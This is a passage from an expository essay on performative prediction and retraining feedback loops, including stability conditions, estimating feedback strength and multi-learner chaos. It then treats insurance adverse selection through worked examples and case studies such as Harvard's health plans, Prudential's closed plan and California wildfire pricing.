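Probabilities also limit how strong linear feedback can be. A default rate must stay between 0 and 100%, so if the straight line held for every possible score, b would have to be between −1 and 1, inclusive. Stronger linear feedback on a probability can hold only over part of the range of scores. Hardt also covers a curved version, in which the log-odds of the outcome depend linearly on the log-odds the model predicted. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the outcome happens to the chance that it doesn't. In this version, retraining with the usual loss for logistic regression follows the same rule.

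Hardt proposes that an institution that cares only about ranking rescale the scores to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Repeated retraining then converges to the signal's ranking for any positive b, though strong feedback slows it. If the signal contributes 10% and the model's influence 90%, each retraining removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the scores and the signal.

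All these results assume some version of the linear response. They also assume common support, meaning that the model can change how common each kind of person is in the data but can't remove any kind. A lender that refuses everyone with a score over 0.25 breaks this condition, because it records no outcomes for the people it refuses. The model must also be flexible enough to give each kind of person the best score for that kind.

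When the feedback strength b differs between people, retraining still converges if the largest |b| is below 1 + δ, but the ranking can change. If two groups both have s = 8% and there is no penalty, a group with b = 0.2 settles at 10% and a group with b = 0.6 settles at 20%. The second group scores higher only because it reacts more strongly to being scored.

### Estimating b from three models

The lender can calculate b from three successive models. Without a penalty, b is the second change in the score divided by the first. Suppose a group's score goes from 5% to 9% and then to 9.8%. The changes are 4 points and 0.8 points, so b is 0.2. The signal is 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 8%, and the stable score is 8/(1 − 0.2) = 10%. The lender could deploy that score at once instead of waiting for retraining to reach it. With a penalty, b is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + δ. For many groups, Hardt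 combines their changes into a single estimate.

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession adds two percentage points to the last figure, the scores go from 5% to 9% to 11.8%, and the estimate of b jumps from 0.2 to 0.7. The lender would then predict a stable score of 18.3%, but the correct figure is 12.5% even if the recession never ends. Hardt shows that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio of changes isolates b only under further assumptions.

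Chance also makes the estimate less reliable. In a group of 1,000 loans with a default rate near 10%, the recorded rate typically differs from the true one by about one percentage point, more than the 0.8-point change used in the calculation. The changes shrink as the models get closer to settling, which makes them even harder to distinguish from chance. A lender could get a clearer estimate soon after a large change of model, or by running a field test designed to measure feedback.

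Drift interferes less with convergence than with measurement. Hardt proves that if |b| always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the influence of the starting model fades even while conditions keep changing. The scores may then not settle at a single value. If conditions repeat in a cycle, the scores also approach a cycle.

### Stability from a random mixture of models

When feedback is too strong for the 2020 theorem, a better search algorithm can't be relied on to find a stable model quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a model that is close enough to stable can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. This is true even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The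 result concerns the worst cases, for models with many parameters that must stay within set limits, so a lender whose model has only a few parameters need not worry much about it.

Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against simply raising the penalty until εβ/γ falls below 1, because this can remove the meaningful equilibria. In the loan example with s = 8% and b = 0.2, plain retraining settles at a predicted default rate of 10%, which matches the actual rate. With a penalty of δ = 1, it settles at a prediction of 4.4%, while 8.9% of borrowers default.

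Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by changing what has to be stable. They study online learning, in which an institution repeatedly deploys a model, sees some data and updates the model. Regret is the institution's total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen afterwards, would have had on the same data. With a no-regret method, the average regret per round approaches zero, whatever data arrive.

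Any deterministic no-regret method provably yields a stable mixture if the loss is bounded. If the institution keeps all T models after T rounds and picks one with equal probability each time it scores someone, then on the resulting data no single model's expected loss would be lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T. This guarantee holds however strongly or abruptly people respond.

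A mixture of the T models can be stable even if none of them, including the latest, is stable and the models keep changing. Like a stable model, a stable mixture may not have the lowest possible loss.

The proof is short because no-regret methods already work against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the model is less adversarial than that. The institution sees only a sample of the reaction in each round, but the sampling errors average out to zero.

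One no-regret method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest round, using a strongly convex loss. In the hospital example, suppose the score starts at 0 and each new score is the average of all outcomes so far. The scores then run 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and approach ½, which is the optimal score. Retraining on the latest year alone is not a no-regret method, because its squared error is 1 every year, while a constant score of ½ would have an error of 0.25 on the same data. Keeping old records can therefore reduce swings in a model's scores. Patients are still treated in some years and not in others, because the hospital treats everyone when the score is ½ and no one when it is just below.

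The result covers plain squared error and the usual loss for logistic regression. When the model has several features, the 2020 theorem generally does not apply to these losses because they are not strongly convex for a single record. One person's record leaves some combinations of parameters undetermined, so the loss for that record is flat in some directions.

A random mixture is awkward for a lender because two applicants with identical files could pay different interest rates by chance. It may also take many deployments to build. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. For 11 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 76 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They prove that no method can do much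 better in the worst case when the permitted error is this small. A platform that updates its model weekly could make 76 deployments in under two years, but a lender that retrains annually could not use the method. If εβ/γ is at most 1 and the loss meets the 2020 conditions, averaging the parameters of their mixture gives a single stable model, so the randomness is unnecessary.

### Populations that respond slowly

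To allow for slow responses, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each year's data depend on the previous year's data as well as the current model. A borrower in arrears one year, for example, often starts the next year in arrears too. If ε limits both effects, they prove that retraining converges when

ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β

With squared error, ε must then be below ½ instead of below 1.

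In one example where repeated retraining fails to settle, average arrears, in hundreds of pounds, are 1 plus ε times last year's arrears plus ε times the score in use. Retraining sets the score equal to last year's arrears, so each year's arrears are 1 plus 2ε times the previous year's. At ε = 0.6, each yearly change in arrears is 1.2 times the one before, so the successive models diverge.

A lender could easily miss this because raising the score by one unit increases arrears by only 0.6 units in the first year, which looks safe. Those arrears carry over, adding 0.36 units in the second year, 0.216 in the third and so on. If the score stays at the higher level, arrears eventually rise by a total of 1.5 units. This long-run effect is ε/(1 − ε), so in this example Brown and colleagues' condition is the original condition applied to the long-run effect.

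A slow response alone does not necessarily make retraining less stable. Suppose 70% of the population responds to each new model while the rest stays as it was. If b = −1.5, retraining would diverge if everyone responded immediately, because each change would be 1.5 times the size of the last, in the opposite direction. With the partial response, each change is 0.75 times the size of the last, so retraining converges. If b = 0.2, the partial response raises the factor from 0.2 to 0.44, so retraining still converges but takes longer.

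Brown and colleagues used the same credit data as Perdomo and colleagues to simulate a 70% response of this kind, and also three groups that learn about a new model at different times. Retraining settled quickly at low ε, but at high ε the models fell into cycles. A later version of *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* suggests waiting several rounds before retraining so that slower groups can catch up, which can reduce the number of retrainings needed. Waiting would not help in the arrears example at ε = 0.6, because the long-run effect of 1.5 is itself too strong.

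Farina and Perdomo extend their result to populations whose response depends on the entire history of models. They guarantee that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that actually arose, though a lender that had used a fixed model from the start might have seen quite different data.

### Several learners at once

Lenders often serve the same borrowers, so one lender's interest rate affects another's defaults. Suppose four lenders share a group of borrowers who would default at a rate of 4% if every lender gave them a score of zero, and each percentage point in any lender's score adds 0.3 of a percentage point to that rate. If only one lender retrained, its model would settle. When all four retrain together, their effects add up to 1.2, and scores that start at zero rise to 4%, 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5% over four rounds. A lender that tested its own model while the others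 kept theirs fixed would measure b = 0.3 and miss the instability. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem by Narang, Faulkner and colleagues that guarantees convergence for several learners. In this example, it requires the four equal effects to add up to less than 1.

When several learners together strongly influence the outcome they predict, repeated updating can also produce chaos. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that all predict the same outcome, as hedge funds might predict a price that their own trades move. Each model is a set of feature weights that add up to one, and higher predictions push the outcome down. After every round, each learner adjusts its weights by an amount that depends on its learning rate, rather than refitting completely.

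This setting has a stable set of models, which is also optimal, and under a mild condition on the features there is only one such set. For any given level of influence, the learners reach it if their learning rates are low enough. But for any fixed learning rate, a large enough total influence leads to Li–Yorke chaos in some cases with only two features. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Predicting the learners' later models then requires knowing exactly where they started.

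The proof also covers a single learner with enough influence, so chaos doesn't require competition. But competition adds influence, and in some settings adding enough learners causes chaos however low their fixed learning rates are. Piliouras and Yu found the same behaviour in simulations where the learners saw only noisy data.

Farina and Perdomo's guarantee extends to any number of learners, however influential, as long as each uses a no-regret method. This is consistent with the chaos result, which assumes fixed learning rates, because common no-regret methods make smaller adjustments over time. The guarantee also applies only to a random mixture of the learners' joint history, so the models don't have to settle.

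### Theorems about numbers that few institutions know

The theory's conditions depend on ε and b, which institutions rarely measure. In the credit simulations, the researchers set ε by hand. A real lender can take the difference between the data from two models it has used and divide it by the distance between the models, but this gives only a lower limit for ε, since another pair of models might produce a larger ratio. The lender can therefore use its records to rule out the condition but not to confirm it. Few lenders know the distribution map well enough to simulate it, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an institution that does can do all its retraining in simulation.

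Farina and Perdomo call the usual limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often act when a score crosses a threshold, and the outcome then jumps. This is right for an individual patient, and it breaks Hardt's assumption of a linear response, but it is often too strong for a whole population. Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients, spread evenly between 0 and 40%, and gives those at 20% or more a treatment that cuts their risk by ten percentage points. Raising every score by one point brings 250 more patients into treatment and prevents about 25 readmissions, so the average readmission rate falls by only 0.25 percentage points and does not jump. The average does jump when many patients with the same score cross the threshold together, as in the example that alternates between 1 and 0.

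The threshold can still keep the scores of some of these patients from settling. Suppose the hospital's model is flexible enough to learn the return rate of each kind of patient separately, and the hospital retrains it on the latest year's data alone. Patients with an untreated risk of 35% settle at a score of 25% and receive treatment every year. Those with an untreated risk below 20% never receive it. But no score is right for patients with an untreated risk from 20% up to 30%, like those in the earlier threshold example, so they get treatment one year and lose it the next. The scores for all the other patients stay the same.

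## Adverse selection as a retraining loop

Many health insurers set next year's premium from last year's claims. This is retraining with a very simple model, a single average for all members. Economists studied how this can go wrong long before the theory of performative prediction existed. They call the cause adverse selection, which means that people who know they are costly to insure tend to buy or keep cover that people who cost less decline or drop at the same price.

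### Why the price changes the average customer

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described adverse selection in the market for used cars, where owners know whether a car is a "lemon" and buyers do not. Siegelman (2024) explains in the review essay *Risky Business* that the price in such a market affects quality as well as demand. When the price falls, owners of good cars keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse. If quality falls fast enough, buyers have no reason to buy even at the lower price, and trade can stop. In insurance the customers hold the private information, so a price rise, rather than a fall, worsens the mix of customers.

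Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz added in 1976 that insurers can compete on the amount of cover as well as on price. Suppose some people have a 10% chance of losing £10,000, others have a 30% chance, and insurers can't tell them apart. Full cover costs an insurer, on average, £1,000 for a low-risk person and £3,000 for a high-risk one. A single price for both groups can't last, because a rival could offer slightly less cover for slightly less money and attract only the low-risk people. To keep high-risk people out of the cheaper policy, insurers give it a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. High-risk people mind a deductible more because they are more likely to have to pay it.

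The deductible may have to be very large. Suppose everyone starts with £20,000, could lose £10,000, and has a textbook attitude to risk (logarithmic utility). The deductible then has to reach about £7,850 before high-risk people prefer full cover at £3,000, so low-risk people can insure only £2,150 of the loss. Everyone still has a policy, but low-risk people have much less cover than they would pay for. Siegelman notes that small changes in the assumptions can alter such results greatly, and that economists found the model hard to test.

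Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010), in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, return to Akerlof's simpler setting, in which the policy is fixed and only its price varies. At each price, they compare the average cost of covering the people who buy with the cost of covering the person only just willing to buy. Under adverse selection, that last buyer costs less than the average, because the people who cost the most to cover are willing to pay the most. Covering someone is worthwhile if they value the cover at more than it costs to provide it to them. But a competitive insurer has to charge the average cost of its buyers, which is more than some lower-cost people are willing to pay.

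Einav and Finkelstein (2011) connect adverse selection to retraining in *Selection in Insurance Markets*. They observe that many health insurers adjust prices to the previous period's average cost, and that this can shrink a market step by step until nobody is left.

### A stable price with most people uninsured

Suppose people's expected claims for the year, s, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, in thousands of pounds. Each person knows their own s and will pay up to s + 0.2 for cover, where the extra 0.2 is the value of not worrying about a large bill. The insurer knows only its members' average claim, and each year it sets the price at last year's average. Until now an employer has paid for everyone's cover, so the first price is 0.5.

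At that price, anyone with expected claims below 0.3 declines. The people who stay have expected claims between 0.3 and 1, which average 0.65, so the insurer loses an average of 0.15 per member and raises the price.

| Year | Price | Share insured | Average claim | Loss per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 55% | 0.725 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 47.5% | 0.7625 | 0.0375 |
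| 4 | 0.7625 | 43.75% | 0.7813 | 0.0188 |
| Eventually | 0.8 | 40% | 0.8 | 0 |

At a price p, the members are the people whose s is at least p − 0.2, and their average claim is halfway between p − 0.2 and 1. The insurer therefore follows the rule

new price = (0.8 + old price)/2

The feedback strength is ½, well within Hardt's condition for convergence, and the distance to the stable price halves every year. The stable price is also perfectly calibrated, since members' claims average 0.8, as the insurer predicts.

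At the stable price, 60% of people end up uninsured, even though each of them would pay 0.2 more than their expected claims. Someone with expected claims of 0.5 would pay 0.7. But the insurer would have to offer that price to everyone, and the people who bought at 0.7 would have average claims of 0.75. A rival that undercut the stable price would lose money for the same reason. Each uninsured person loses 0.2 of value, an average loss of 0.12 per person across the whole population.

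A loop can be stable and still drive most people out of the pool. The feedback strength determines whether the price settles and how quickly, while the number of people left depends on how much people value protection compared with how much their costs differ. If each person would pay s + v instead of s + 0.2, the price settles at 1 − v and the share insured is 2v. The feedback strength is ½ in all these cases, but only 10% of people stay when v = 0.05, and almost everyone stays as v approaches 0.5.

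The starting price can also affect where retraining settles. Suppose 90 people would each cost an insurer £1,000 in claims and would pay £1,500 for cover, while 10 others would each cost £4,000 and would pay £5,000. At a price of £1,300 everyone buys, and claims average £1,300. At £4,000 only the ten expensive people buy, and claims average £4,000. Both prices are stable. An insurer that cautiously starts at £2,000 attracts only the ten, raises its price to £4,000 and stays there, and its records contain no evidence that £1,300 would work. Einav and colleagues take the lowest break-even price as the equilibrium, which makes sense if competitors would undercut any higher one, but a lone insurer that only retrains has no competitors to push its price down.

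### Pricing below claims

Suppose the insurer in the example adds Hardt's penalty, with δ = 0.1, so that each year's price is last year's average claim divided by 1.1. The price then settles at 0.667, and 53% of people are insured, compared with 40% before. But the members' claims average 0.733, so the insurer loses 0.067 per member every year, and the penalty amounts to a subsidy that someone has to fund.

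A direct subsidy of 0.067 per member would have the same effect. It would lower the price by 0.133, twice the subsidy, because the lower price attracts members with lower claims, who bring the average claim down further. In general, linear feedback multiplies the direct effect of a subsidy, or of any other lasting change to the price, by 1/(1 − b).

### Harvard and the Massachusetts state employees

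In the early 1990s Harvard University offered its roughly 10,000 employees several health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which manage members' care to hold down costs, and one plan with more generous coverage. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) reports that in 1994 the family premium employees paid for the generous plan was about $500 higher than for an HMO, in 1996 dollars, and about 20% of employees chose the generous plan.

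Harvard had a deficit, so it began contributing the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. About half the employees moved to this rule in 1995 and the rest in 1996. Harvard also pressed its insurers to cut premiums. HMO premiums fell by almost $1,000 in 1995, but the generous plan's premium did not change. The extra charge for the generous plan rose to about $1,000, and enrolment fell to 15%. The people who left were 46 on average, compared with 51 for those who stayed. The plan lost money and raised its premium. In 1996 the extra charge passed $2,000, and enrolment fell to about 9%. The people who left that year were again younger, and had been 20% healthier than the average employee. After another large loss, Harvard and the insurer closed the plan rather than raise the premium again.

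The new contribution rule and the cheaper HMOs prompted the first departures, which then led to more. In *Paying for Health Insurance*, Cutler and Reber (1996) estimate that selection made the long-run fall in demand three times as large as the short-run fall. If the responses had been linear, this would imply a feedback strength of about two thirds. By that rough estimate, the premium might eventually have settled, but at a level neither Harvard nor the insurer would accept.

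Some plans that appear to collapse in this way may simply be poor value. *Death Spiral or Euthanasia?* examines another large employer, which replaced a fixed contribution with one that took account of workers' risk. This should have reduced adverse selection against the most generous plan, but it had no discernible effect. The paper suggests that in some reported death spirals, workers were steadily leaving a product that would have been inefficient for almost all of them even without adverse selection. At Harvard, the repeated losses and the fact that younger people left are good evidence that selection happened, but they don't show that the plan was worth its full cost to the people who stayed.

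The Group Insurance Commission, which bought cover for about 133,000 Massachusetts state and local employees, also offered a generous plan alongside HMOs. The generous plan's premium was about $2,500 higher than the HMOs'. But employees paid only 10% of the premium for whichever plan they chose, or 15% from 1995, so the generous plan cost them about $600 more, including an optional extra that most of them took. About 30% of employees were in the plan in the early 1990s, and 27% were still in it in 1997.

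Proportional subsidies weaken the feedback. If members pay a share k of the premium, a one-unit rise in the premium raises what they pay by only k, so the feedback strength falls from b to kb. In the worked example, if an employer paid 60% of the premium, the premium would stay at 0.5 and members would pay 0.2. Even the healthiest person would accept that price, so everyone would stay in the pool.

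Selection continued in Massachusetts, but slowly. About 2% of the generous plan's members moved to an HMO each year, and before moving they had spent only 68% as much as the plan's average member. Cutler and Zeckhauser attribute the plan's survival to tight management as well as the subsidy. For example, hiring a specialist company to manage mental health care cut that spending from $25 million a year to $10 million.

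Proportional subsidies also weaken competition. If an employer pays 90% of the premium, a plan that raises its price by $1 costs the employee only 10 cents more. HMO premiums fell by 9.7% a year at Harvard between 1994 and 1996, compared with 2.9% a year in Massachusetts. Harvard and Massachusetts are only two employers, too few to prove that the contribution rule caused the difference. But Cutler and Reber estimate that Harvard's premiums fell by nearly 10% relative to those in the Boston area, while adverse selection caused a loss equal to 2% of health spending. They conclude that the reform was worthwhile even though it eliminated the generous plan.

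### A plan with no new members

In 1981 the insurer Prudential stopped selling an individual health plan it had offered since 1973, but continued to cover existing members. Frech and Smith (2015), in *Anatomy of a Slow-Motion Health Insurance Death Spiral*, follow the plan to 2009. On its standard terms, the yearly premium for a man in Los Angeles who was 32 in 1980 rose from $526 to $117,361 by the time he was 61. Ageing accounts for only about a threefold increase. The plan gained more than 200,000 new members in its best year, but by 2008 only 681 policies remained nationwide.

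An insurer that checks applicants' health before accepting them steadily gains new members with fairly low claims. Once Prudential closed the plan, they stopped joining. Healthy members could still leave for cheaper insurance, but members who had become ill could not easily get cover elsewhere. The average claim would have risen somewhat even if nobody had left, because people's health worsens with time, but the loss of healthy members raised it further. State regulators reinforced the loop by requiring insurers to justify premiums partly by past claims.

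The spiral took 28 years because Prudential subsidised the plan. It limited premium increases from 1990 onward, most strictly in the 1990s. Without those limits, the man in Los Angeles would have faced a premium of $205,438 in 2009. Frech and Smith estimate that Californian premiums were by then about seven times what they would have been if the plan had stayed open. They had worked as consultants for people suing Prudential over related matters, and the sevenfold figure depends on their estimate of normal premium growth. However, the premiums come from Prudential's rate tables and filings, and no plausible rate of medical inflation would explain them.

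### When regulators set one price for everyone

Employees who leave a generous plan usually move to another plan. A spiral in a whole market requires people to give up insurance altogether, which is a much bigger step. Community rating provides a test of whether they do. It requires an insurer to charge everyone the same premium for a given plan, whatever their health. Pure community rating also bars insurers from pricing by age, so young people pay more than before. If enough of them drop out, the premium has to rise again.

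New York introduced pure community rating for individuals and small firms in April 1993. One insurer raised its premiums for single men under 30 by 170%. Coverage in the small-firm market then fell and the insured population got older, as would happen in an adverse selection spiral. In *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002) found almost identical changes in Pennsylvania, which had no reform, and Connecticut, which had only a moderate one. They also compared small firms with large ones, which the rule did not cover. Their preferred estimate of the reform's effect on coverage was zero.

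The type of insurance did change. The share of New York's insured small firms that offered HMOs rose by about 25 percentage points but hardly changed in the other two states. This is close to what Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts. Low-risk people stayed insured but moved to more limited cover, which high-risk people find less attractive. An insurer that sold only generous policies could have seen all the signs of a death spiral while the total number of insured people stayed the same.

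Clemens (2014), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, disputes the finding of no effect. Clemens found that private coverage in several states with strict community rating fell by about eight percentage points within three years, relative to other markets. The fall grew from year to year, so earlier researchers who averaged over the whole period would have understated its eventual size. This criticism is reasonable because repricing takes several rounds to have its full effect. But it probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement about New York. Buchmueller and DiNardo's estimate had a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points, so an average fall of even four points would be hard to reconcile with it. The effect may have differed between states.

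Clemens also uses an invented market of 300 people to show how much a few very expensive people can matter. In it, 200 people cost $3,000 a year, 80 cost $5,000 and 20 cost $10,000. Each person would pay up to $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 more than they cost, and the insurer needs $1,300 per member for administration. If everyone joined, the premium would be $5,300, which is too much for 125 of the people who cost $3,000. As they and others leave, the premium rises to $6,014, $7,729, $8,300 and finally $11,300, and only ten people stay.

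If a public programme covers the 20 most expensive people instead, the private premium settles at about $5,330 and 155 people buy private insurance, up from 10 without the programme. In real data, Clemens found that private coverage recovered in the community-rated states when they expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The recovery was largest where the expansion took in the most unhealthy adults.

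The example also shows that a few rounds of repricing can give a misleading estimate of feedback. The premium rises by $714, $1,714, $571 and then $3,000. An insurer that compared the second and third increases would calculate a feedback strength of about 0.33 and expect the premium to settle soon, but the fourth increase is the largest.

### Selection without much damage

Adverse selection can occur and cause only a small loss. Einav and colleagues studied health insurance at the aluminium company Alcoa, where employees with similar jobs faced different prices for the same options because they worked in different parts of the company. When prices were higher, the employees who still bought insurance cost more to insure on average, as the theory predicts. But in a competitive market, the resulting loss would have been just under $10 per employee per year, about 3% of the value at stake. They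 stress that this estimate applies only to Alcoa. It also includes only the harm from inefficient prices for existing policies, and adverse selection may do more harm by stopping insurers from offering some policies.

Some markets have hardly any selection to amplify a price rise. Einav and Finkelstein (2023), in *Empirical analyses of selection and welfare in insurance markets*, describe a study of flood insurance in the United States, where reforms raised the average price by 91% over six years. Many people dropped their cover, but the average claims of those who kept it rose by less than 4%. If premiums and claims were initially of similar size, that is a feedback strength of about 0.04 or less. Another study of the same market found that people with lower expected claims were more likely to let their policies lapse as time passed. An insurer's average claim could therefore rise even if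 its price stayed constant.

Adverse selection can have a large effect on price without causing a large overall loss. A Chinese online lender offered potential borrowers randomly chosen interest rates, and researchers used the results to estimate that adverse selection would raise the market rate to about 30%, compared with 9% if lenders had the same information as borrowers. The overall loss would be modest because most people who wanted a loan would take one even at the higher rate. The main effect would be that safe borrowers pay much more.

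### When low-risk people buy more

Sometimes the people most eager to buy insurance are the cheapest to insure, which economists call advantageous selection. In the American market for long-term care insurance, cautious people are more likely to buy a policy and less likely to go into a nursing home. Older Americans who buy private insurance to supplement Medicare, the public programme, tend to be healthier than those who don't. Siegelman reports that researchers have linked this difference to cognitive ability, while the causes of advantageous selection in general remain in dispute.

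Advantageous selection reverses the sign of the feedback. Suppose again that costs, s, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this time including administration, but that each person will pay up to 1.2 − s, so the people who cost least to insure will pay the most. At price p, people with s up to 1.2 − p buy insurance, and their average cost is (1.2 − p)/2, so the feedback strength is −½. A price that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.3875, and eventually settles at 0.4, with 80% of people insured.

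A price rise now improves the pool, so there is no death spiral, but too many people buy insurance. People with costs above 0.6 value the cover at less than it costs to provide, yet those between 0.6 and 0.8 buy it because lower-cost members keep the price down. A tax on insurance would help, while a subsidy or a requirement to buy would make the problem worse. An insurer can't tell which of these situations it is in just from knowing that its price has settled.

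### Subsidies and mandates

The standard remedy for adverse selection is a mandate, which stabilises the pool by requiring everyone to buy insurance. In the worked example where people would pay s + 0.2, a mandate covers everyone at a price of 0.5 and recovers the whole loss of 0.12 per head. But the 30% of people whose expected claims are below 0.3 are worse off, because they have to pay more than the insurance is worth to them. Most of the benefit goes to people with high claims.

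In 2006 Massachusetts required residents to have health insurance and penalised those without it. According to research described in Einav and Finkelstein's 2023 survey, the average cost of insured people fell, and welfare rose by just over 4% per person among those with incomes above three times the poverty line. The fall in cost fits the theory of adverse selection, since the mandate brought in healthier people.

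Most of the state's poorer residents valued insurance at well below their own expected costs, probably because they could get a good deal of free care without it, so adverse selection was not the main obstacle to covering them. Retraining the pricing model can't bring them into the pool, because a price low enough to attract them would not cover their own claims. In Sweden, researchers found adverse selection in optional unemployment insurance but concluded that a subsidy would be better than a mandate, because a substantial number of workers valued the extra cover at less than it cost.

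A mandate can also shift adverse selection to the choice of plan. If people must have some insurance but can choose how much, the low-risk people the mandate brings in tend to choose the cheapest plan. This lowers that plan's average claim and its price, which draws members away from generous plans. Fewer people may then have generous cover than before the mandate.

A subsidy keeps the choice voluntary but needs funding. To insure everyone in the worked example, the price would have to fall to 0.2. Claims would average 0.5, so the subsidy would cost 0.3 per person. Most of that money is a transfer, so the loss to society is only what is wasted in raising it. If raising each pound of tax wastes 30p, that loss is 0.09, less than the 0.12 gained. At Alcoa, by contrast, Einav and colleagues estimate that raising the money for the ideal subsidy would cost about five times as much as the subsidy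 would gain.

Insurers can also stabilise a pool by changing what they sell. In rural Pakistan, researchers offered hospital insurance at random prices, to individuals in some villages and only to whole households in others. When individuals could choose, those with the highest expected costs were most likely to buy. Selling only to households removed most of this selection, because a family could not insure just its sickest member. The researchers estimate that in a competitive market, household policies would cover more than three times the share of people that individual policies would.

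## What finer risk scores do to insurance pools

In the earlier example of a shrinking pool, expected claims ran evenly from 0 to 1, in thousands of pounds, and each person would pay up to 0.2 more than their own expected claims. A single price settled at 0.8, with 40% of people insured. Suppose a score now tells the insurer which half of the range each person is in. Retraining settles at a price of 0.3 in the lower half and 0.8 in the upper half, and 80% of people buy. With three equal bands everyone buys, because even the person with the lowest expected claims in each band will pay more than the band's average. A fairly crude score can therefore keep everyone insured, as long as its bands are narrow enough relative to the extra amount people will pay for protection.

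The argument that better scores cure adverse selection depends on customers knowing their own risk and acting on it, and on the score capturing what they know. It also requires that all insurers have the same score and are free to price on it, that people can afford the new prices, and that scoring people doesn't change their behaviour or the records about them.

Wildfire insurance does not fit the premise that customers know more about their risk than insurers do. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) observes that homeowners struggle to judge the risk of rare disasters, while insurers can buy simulations of them. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies an insurer with this kind of statistical advantage. Finely tuned contracts would help the insurer sort customers but might also reveal what it knows, so it does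 best to disclose its information in some cases and pool customers in others.

Most American mortgage lenders require home insurance, so few owners can leave the market. On the standard account, adverse selection should therefore be small. But it can also arise because one insurer knows more than another about the same house.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse was first studied in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, an insurer that wins a customer by offering the lowest price may be the one that most underestimated the risk.

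Suppose the expected yearly wildfire losses of a class of houses run evenly from $0 to $1,000. Insurer A can't tell these houses apart, so it charges $500 for each. Insurer B buys a better model and charges each house its own expected loss. Owners of houses with expected losses below $500 choose B. The rest choose A, whose losses now average $750 per house, $250 more than it charges. A retrains and raises its price to $750, but then it keeps only houses with expected losses above $750, which average $875. Because the feedback strength is ½, A's price converges, and its limit is $1,000, where A has no customers left. The houses haven't changed, and the average expected loss for the class is still $500.

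Switching insurers takes effort, which slows this process. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, model a market in which customers change insurer only to save more than an amount δ. One insurer starts with a share α of the customers and learns every house's expected loss. Its rivals know only that losses run evenly from 0 to a maximum, M. The rivals break even at

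price = M − δ√((1 + 3α)/(1 − α))

With M = $1,000, δ = $100 and α = 20%, this is $859. For houses with expected losses up to about $709, the informed insurer charges $759, a price just low enough to take them all from its rivals. For houses with expected losses between about $709 and $959, it charges $959 and keeps only its existing customers. It turns away riskier houses. The average price rises from $500 to about $793, although no house has become more likely to burn. Even the owner of a house with no risk pays $759, because the informed insurer only needs to undercut rivals who can't tell that the house is safe.

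A better risk score can make the market worse when only one insurer has it. Boomhower and colleagues expect competition between several well-informed insurers to bring prices closer to cost. In their model, giving the other insurers even a rough version of the information also lowers the average price in a wide range of cases.

### Wildfire scores in California

Boomhower and colleagues examined about 100,000 houses in 400 California zip codes. California insurers must file their pricing formulas with the state, so the researchers could calculate what six large insurers would charge for each house. They took the expected wildfire losses from a commercial simulation model. They estimated that each extra dollar of expected loss should raise the price by $1.00 to $1.18, with up to 18 cents covering the cost of holding capital against a disastrous year.

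| Insurer | Share of variation in wildfire risk its classes capture | Price rise per extra $1 of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 82% | $1.10 |
| Liberty Mutual | 47% | $2.46 |
| USAA | 43% | $2.17 |
| Allstate | 18% | $2.87 |
| Nationwide | 16% | $3.42 |

State Farm divides the state into squares one kilometre across, while Allstate and Nationwide use broad risk categories. The insurers with coarser scores charge much more for risky classes than the average losses in those classes would justify, which makes sense if they expect to attract the riskiest houses in each class. When the researchers grouped State Farm's prices by its rivals' classes, the prices rose by only $0.91 to $1.01 for each extra dollar of average loss, so the houses themselves don't explain the rivals' steeper price increases.

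The researchers could not see which houses each insurer covered, so the evidence of selection comes from a simulation. They assigned every house to the cheaper of State Farm and one rival. When the rival was Allstate, the houses it won had expected wildfire losses about 68% higher than similar-looking houses that went to State Farm. If customers switched only to save more than $500, the gap fell to about 23%. Only about 8% of California customers cancel their policies each year, so the real gap may take a long time to develop.

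Price regulation can lead insurers to refuse houses instead of charging more for them. Insurers' requests for rate increases cluster at 6.9%, because a costly public hearing becomes more likely above that level. An insurer that can't charge enough to cover claims on the houses it wins may do better to stop competing for them. In 2021 Allstate and Nationwide refused new policies to most houses with wildfire scores above 30, on a scale from 5 to 100, while State Farm accepted far more. By 2025 State Farm was limiting new policies too, so poor information can't be the only reason insurers withdraw. Building costs and other claims had also risen.

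### Who pays more, and who reduces their risk

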